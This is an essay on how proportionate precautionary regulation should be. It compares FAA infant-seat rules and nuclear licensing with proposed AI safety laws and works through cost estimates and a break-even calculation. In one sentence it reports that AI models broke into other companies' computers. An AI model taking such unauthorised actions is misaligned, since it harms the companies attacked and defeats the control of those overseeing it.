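The European Commission tried to reconcile precaution with proportionality long before it had to regulate AI. Its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) acknowledges the dilemma of balancing people's freedom against reducing risk. According to the Commission's summary at the time, precautionary measures should be proportionate. Officials should examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and review the measures as new data come in.

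A provisional rule works well for a food additive, because further studies can settle most of the doubt. But evidence about a rare AI catastrophe may not be available until one happens, so a provisional rule on AI could last indefinitely, with no result that would justify lifting it.

Under the precautionary principle, a manufacturer may have to prove that a product isn't dangerous, although EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* says officials must decide this case by case and can't require it for all products. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless in every use, so requiring that proof would be a ban. Developers might be able to meet a narrower requirement to rule out a few named dangers, such as help with a nerve agent.

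### Why babies can fly on a parent's lap

Safety regulators sometimes decline to require a margin that would clearly protect people. Builders have argued against requiring arc-fault breakers because of their cost. The FAA declined to require child seats on airliners because it expected the requirement to cause deaths.

Children under two may fly on an adult's lap in the United States, usually for free. The FAA's *Flying with Children* tells parents that an adult's arms can't hold a baby securely in turbulence, and "strongly urges" them to use an approved child seat. But using one usually means buying the child a ticket. The FAA's *Child Restraint Systems* (2005) raises the concern that, if the seats were required, some families would drive to avoid the extra fare, and driving is more dangerous than flying. That August the agency announced that it wouldn't require the seats.

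Six years after the decision, the FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) found three deaths in 32 years that child seats would have prevented, including one on United Flight 232, and none since 1994. Accidents had become so rare that the agency expected a child-seat requirement to save at most one baby every 10 to 15 years.

On the other side, a ticket for the baby would raise the cost of a trip by 45% for an average family. The FAA assumed that a third of families would then drive on trips under 500 miles, with smaller shares on longer ones. About 14% of all families flying with babies would switch, and over ten years they would drive an extra 6.4 billion miles. The agency estimated 11.3 deaths per billion miles for careful parents on interstate highways:

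6.4 × 11.3 ≈ 72 extra deaths

Pediatricians had reached a similar conclusion earlier. UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths than it prevents* (2003) reports their estimate that the rule would do net harm if as few as 5 to 10% of families drove instead. Even if no families switched to driving, at $200 a trip the rule would cost about $1.3 billion per life saved, roughly 90 times today's value of a statistical life.

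The weak point in the FAA's argument is how many families would switch to driving, which the FAA assumed and didn't measure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and had long recommended child seats, challenged that assumption in *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004) by looking at what happened when Americans flew less. Airline passenger numbers fell 8.3% between 2000 and 2002, mostly because of the September 11 attacks. Over the same period, deaths of children under five in motor vehicles also fell, from 539 to 472.

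This doesn't refute the FAA. Its 72 deaths come to about seven a year, among people of all ages, and the United States had more than 30,000 deaths a year in cars and light trucks. An effect that small wouldn't show up in national totals, especially while child seats in cars were making children safer anyway. The FAA's conclusion would also hold even if its assumptions were far off. By its figures, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if just one family in 500 drove instead of flying. The pediatricians' threshold is at least 25 times higher, but by either analysis, a fairly small share of families switching to driving would be enough for the rule to do more harm than good.

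The NTSB also argued that free or discounted seats for babies should not cost airlines many full fares, since only 73% of seats were full in 2003. With free seats, families would have had no extra fare to avoid by driving. By 2011 planes were 83% full, which made free seats less realistic. Still, the harm the FAA feared came from the price of the extra ticket, and paying for the same safety margin another way might have avoided it.

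### Did safety rules kill nuclear power?

Critics of strict regulation often say that the same effect happened with nuclear power on a vast scale. They argue that US rules made reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal instead, and that the coal killed far more people than the reactors would have.

Coal power is clearly more dangerous than nuclear power. Our World in Data, a research site, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mainly through air pollution. Its estimate for nuclear power is about 0.03, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Regulation may explain some of that gap, since strictly regulated reactors produced most of the nuclear electricity.

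The dispute is about how much the rules raised costs. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tighter US regulation had quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of a reactor between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. Regulators often changed requirements during construction, so builders had to redesign the plant or tear out finished work while paying interest on their loans.

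International comparisons partly support this. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs climbed steeply in the US but generally rose much less elsewhere, and in some places they fell. So reactors don't have to get more expensive. But South Korea, where costs fell, also repeatedly built similar designs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its rules from that of practice.

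Other evidence suggests causes besides regulation for the rise in nuclear construction costs. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase in US costs from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. The two newest US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. Work had begun before the detailed design was finished, and the company that designed the reactors went bankrupt partway through construction.

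Utilities also had reasons other than safety to stop ordering reactors. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after 1973, and utilities canceled many orders before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Regulation probably contributed a good deal to rising costs, partly because inspections and redesigns also add to soft costs. The claim that regulation was the main reason coal won is much less certain.

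Japan offers cleaner evidence that caution about nuclear power can cause deaths. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, it shut down its reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised the price of electricity. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that people in large cities then used less heating, and estimated that at least 1,280 died as a result by 2014. But their estimate is for shutting down existing plants, so it doesn't show what a stricter or looser design rule would have done.

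US policy has moved toward the critics. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told the commission to reconsider two cautious practices: assuming that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk, and requiring operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable." The final rules are due by November 2026. Reactors take years to build, so it will be a long time before anyone can tell whether the changes make them cheaper, and even longer before anyone knows whether the reactors are less safe.

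### What would AI rules cost?

The cost of AI safety rules is also disputed. In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much such rules would slow American developers in that race. He considered rules like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, plus a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities.

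Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests, had annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company because it pays higher salaries. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would cost about 0.1% of the low estimate. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He thought later demands, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips, might add another 1%.

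He estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, so a 2% loss would reduce its advantage to about 9.8 times. He considered this trivial compared with the effect of selling China advanced chips.

The percentage is much higher for smaller companies. Testing costs roughly the same for a cheap model as for an expensive one, so for a start-up that spends $100 million on training, the same $25 million of tests would add 25%. That is a good reason for laws to exempt small developers, as Illinois does with its audits.

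Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, accepted most of Alexander's points but not the conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that a company can't separate safety work from its other work by hiring some evaluators and letting them run, because other teams have to wait for them. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in the legal department. He says the strain they put on the business is far greater than their share of the staff. He also thinks that compliance grows over time, as it changes a company's culture and whom it can hire, and that governments seldom remove rules.

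Alexander answered in the comments that Krishnan was double-counting, because the increase from a thousandth to a hundredth was already meant to cover complexity, staffing and delay. According to Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan replied that he accepted 1 to 2% as an insider's view of the extra cost, but objected to treating friction as a tax on a company's budget because he sees it as a limit on the company's speed.

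A tax and a slowdown do behave differently. A 2% tax leaves a company about 2% behind in any given year, while the effect of a rule that makes every round of development take 5% longer compounds. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the rate in one of Anthropic's examples, the company's models would have about 10% less effective compute after one year than they would have had without the rule, and 27% less after three years. That 27% gap is equivalent to a delay of less than two months. Alexander puts the American lead at one to two years, so a 5% slowdown would use up roughly a tenth of it over the three years. A 30% slowdown would cause a delay of about eight months over the same period, which could decide a close race.

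Krishnan is therefore right about the kind of burden involved, but he doesn't estimate its size, which determines how strict a rule is proportionate. The example of Facebook's lawyers doesn't help much, because nobody has measured how much they slow the company down, and he concedes that they may prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

Krishnan's prediction that rules grow has held up better. When Alexander wrote, the main demands were disclosure and incident reporting. Within about a year, Illinois had required audits and a senator had proposed licensing every advanced model. But lawmakers were partly responding to new evidence, because AI models had broken into other companies' computers in the meantime. Krishnan sees aviation after the September 11 attacks as a set of rules that kept expanding, while Alexander sees it as the kind of panic that modest rules could prevent by making a disaster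 less likely.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further than Alexander and argues that good rules barely slow an industry down. Abiri says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla. Most of the research behind this concerns pollution rules, where companies knew what they had to reduce and could measure it. It provides little evidence about the effects of a license that depends on an official's judgment of a new kind of model.

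### A break-even sum

With a cost and a value per life, it is possible to work out how much good a rule has to do. A rule that reduces the chance of a disaster pays for itself if

reduction in probability > cost of the rule / (deaths × value per life)

Take Alexander's 1% and his low estimate of $25 billion for a training run. The rule then costs $250 million per model. Suppose the disaster would kill 10,000 people, at $14.2 million each:

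$250 million / (10,000 × $14.2 million) ≈ 0.18%

The rule is worth having if it lowers the chance that this model causes such a disaster by at least about 0.18 percentage points, or one in 570. If Krishnan is right and the true cost is ten times as high, the rule has to lower it by at least 1.8 points. The table shows how the required reduction changes with the size of the disaster.

| Cost of the rule per model | 1,000 deaths | 10,000 deaths | 1 million deaths |
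| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $250 million | 1.8 points | 0.18 points | 0.0018 points |
| $2.5 billion | 18 points | 1.8 points | 0.018 points |

A rule can't remove more risk than there is. If each model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, the cheaper rule has to eliminate about a sixth of that risk to justify its cost, which seems achievable. The expensive rule would cost more than it saved even if it eliminated the risk entirely. If the chance is only 0.1%, the same is true of both rules. People who agree about every cost in the table can therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI rules because they estimate the risk differently.

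Karels had records from which to calculate the risk of household electrocution, but nobody has such records for the starting risk from AI. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what someone must believe than for settling who is right. An opponent of the $250 million rule has to think that the risk of a disaster killing 10,000 people is well below 1% per model, or that the rule would barely reduce it.

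The number of models matters too. If five companies each train four such models a year, the cheaper rule costs $5 billion a year. To be worth that cost, it has to reduce the yearly chance of a disaster from any of the 20 models by about 3.5 percentage points.

### What the sum leaves out

Delay can also cause deaths, as the child-seat case suggests. Suppose a new model would help doctors prevent 2,000 deaths a year, and a licensing process holds it back for three months. The delay would lead to 500 deaths, valued at $7.1 billion, or 28 times the $250 million testing cost in the example. To justify both costs, the rule would have to reduce the chance of the 10,000-death disaster by about 5 percentage points. This assumes that the older models already in use wouldn't save those patients and that hospitals would adopt the new one immediately. Neither is likely, so the real loss would usually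 be smaller, though it could still be much larger than the cost of testing.

The possibility of irreversible harm favors stricter rules. The value of a statistical life comes from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and economists never meant it to price the end of humanity. Multiplying it by 8 billion people gives about $114,000 trillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. By that figure, the $250 million rule pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 450 million. Almost any rule passes such a test, including useless ones, because nobody can tell so small a reduction from none.

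Alexander responds to this by arguing that the chance isn't tiny. In his reply to Krishnan, he agrees that regulation is probably neutral or harmful in most possible futures, but thinks the futures in which it prevents extinction are likely enough to take seriously. Giving up that chance to prevent extinction for a 1 to 2% gain in speed would be, in his words, "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller." Krishnan answers that this assumes the rules under discussion would prevent extinction, which he doubts.

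The calculation should include that doubt too. If a rule has only a one-in-four chance of working as intended, it has to achieve four times as much when it does work, or 0.7 points in the basic example. One of Krishnan's readers adds that the leading companies already do most of what Alexander asks for. If so, a law requiring it would cost them little, but it would also prevent little, except at a company that would otherwise have skipped the tests or might stop doing them later.

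Developers outside the rule's reach are the closest parallel to the families who drive. If a strict rule delays or restricts American models, some customers will switch to models from companies that don't comply, including models they can download and run without any safeguards. The rule then reduces one risk and increases another, and any estimate of its net effect has to count both. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it declined to bind itself alone.

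How much this matters depends partly on how long a lead over competitors lasts. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that sacrificing safety for such a brief lead makes no sense. Alexander's argument relies on America having a large, lasting advantage in computing power, which gives it time to be careful. Both favor regulation, but they can't both be right about the lead. If Abiri is right, a country that regulates alone gives up little lasting advantage, but its rule also covers less of the danger, because equally capable models from elsewhere will soon be available.

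These omissions affect some rungs of the ladder much more than others. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident doesn't delay anyone, so the $250 million estimate is probably too high for those duties. A slow approval process can cost far more than its paperwork, and neither Alexander nor Krishnan estimated the cost of the delay. A legal deadline for the regulator's decision would limit that cost, but the 18 months that nuclear regulators now have would be too long for AI, since a leading model is usually out of date by then.
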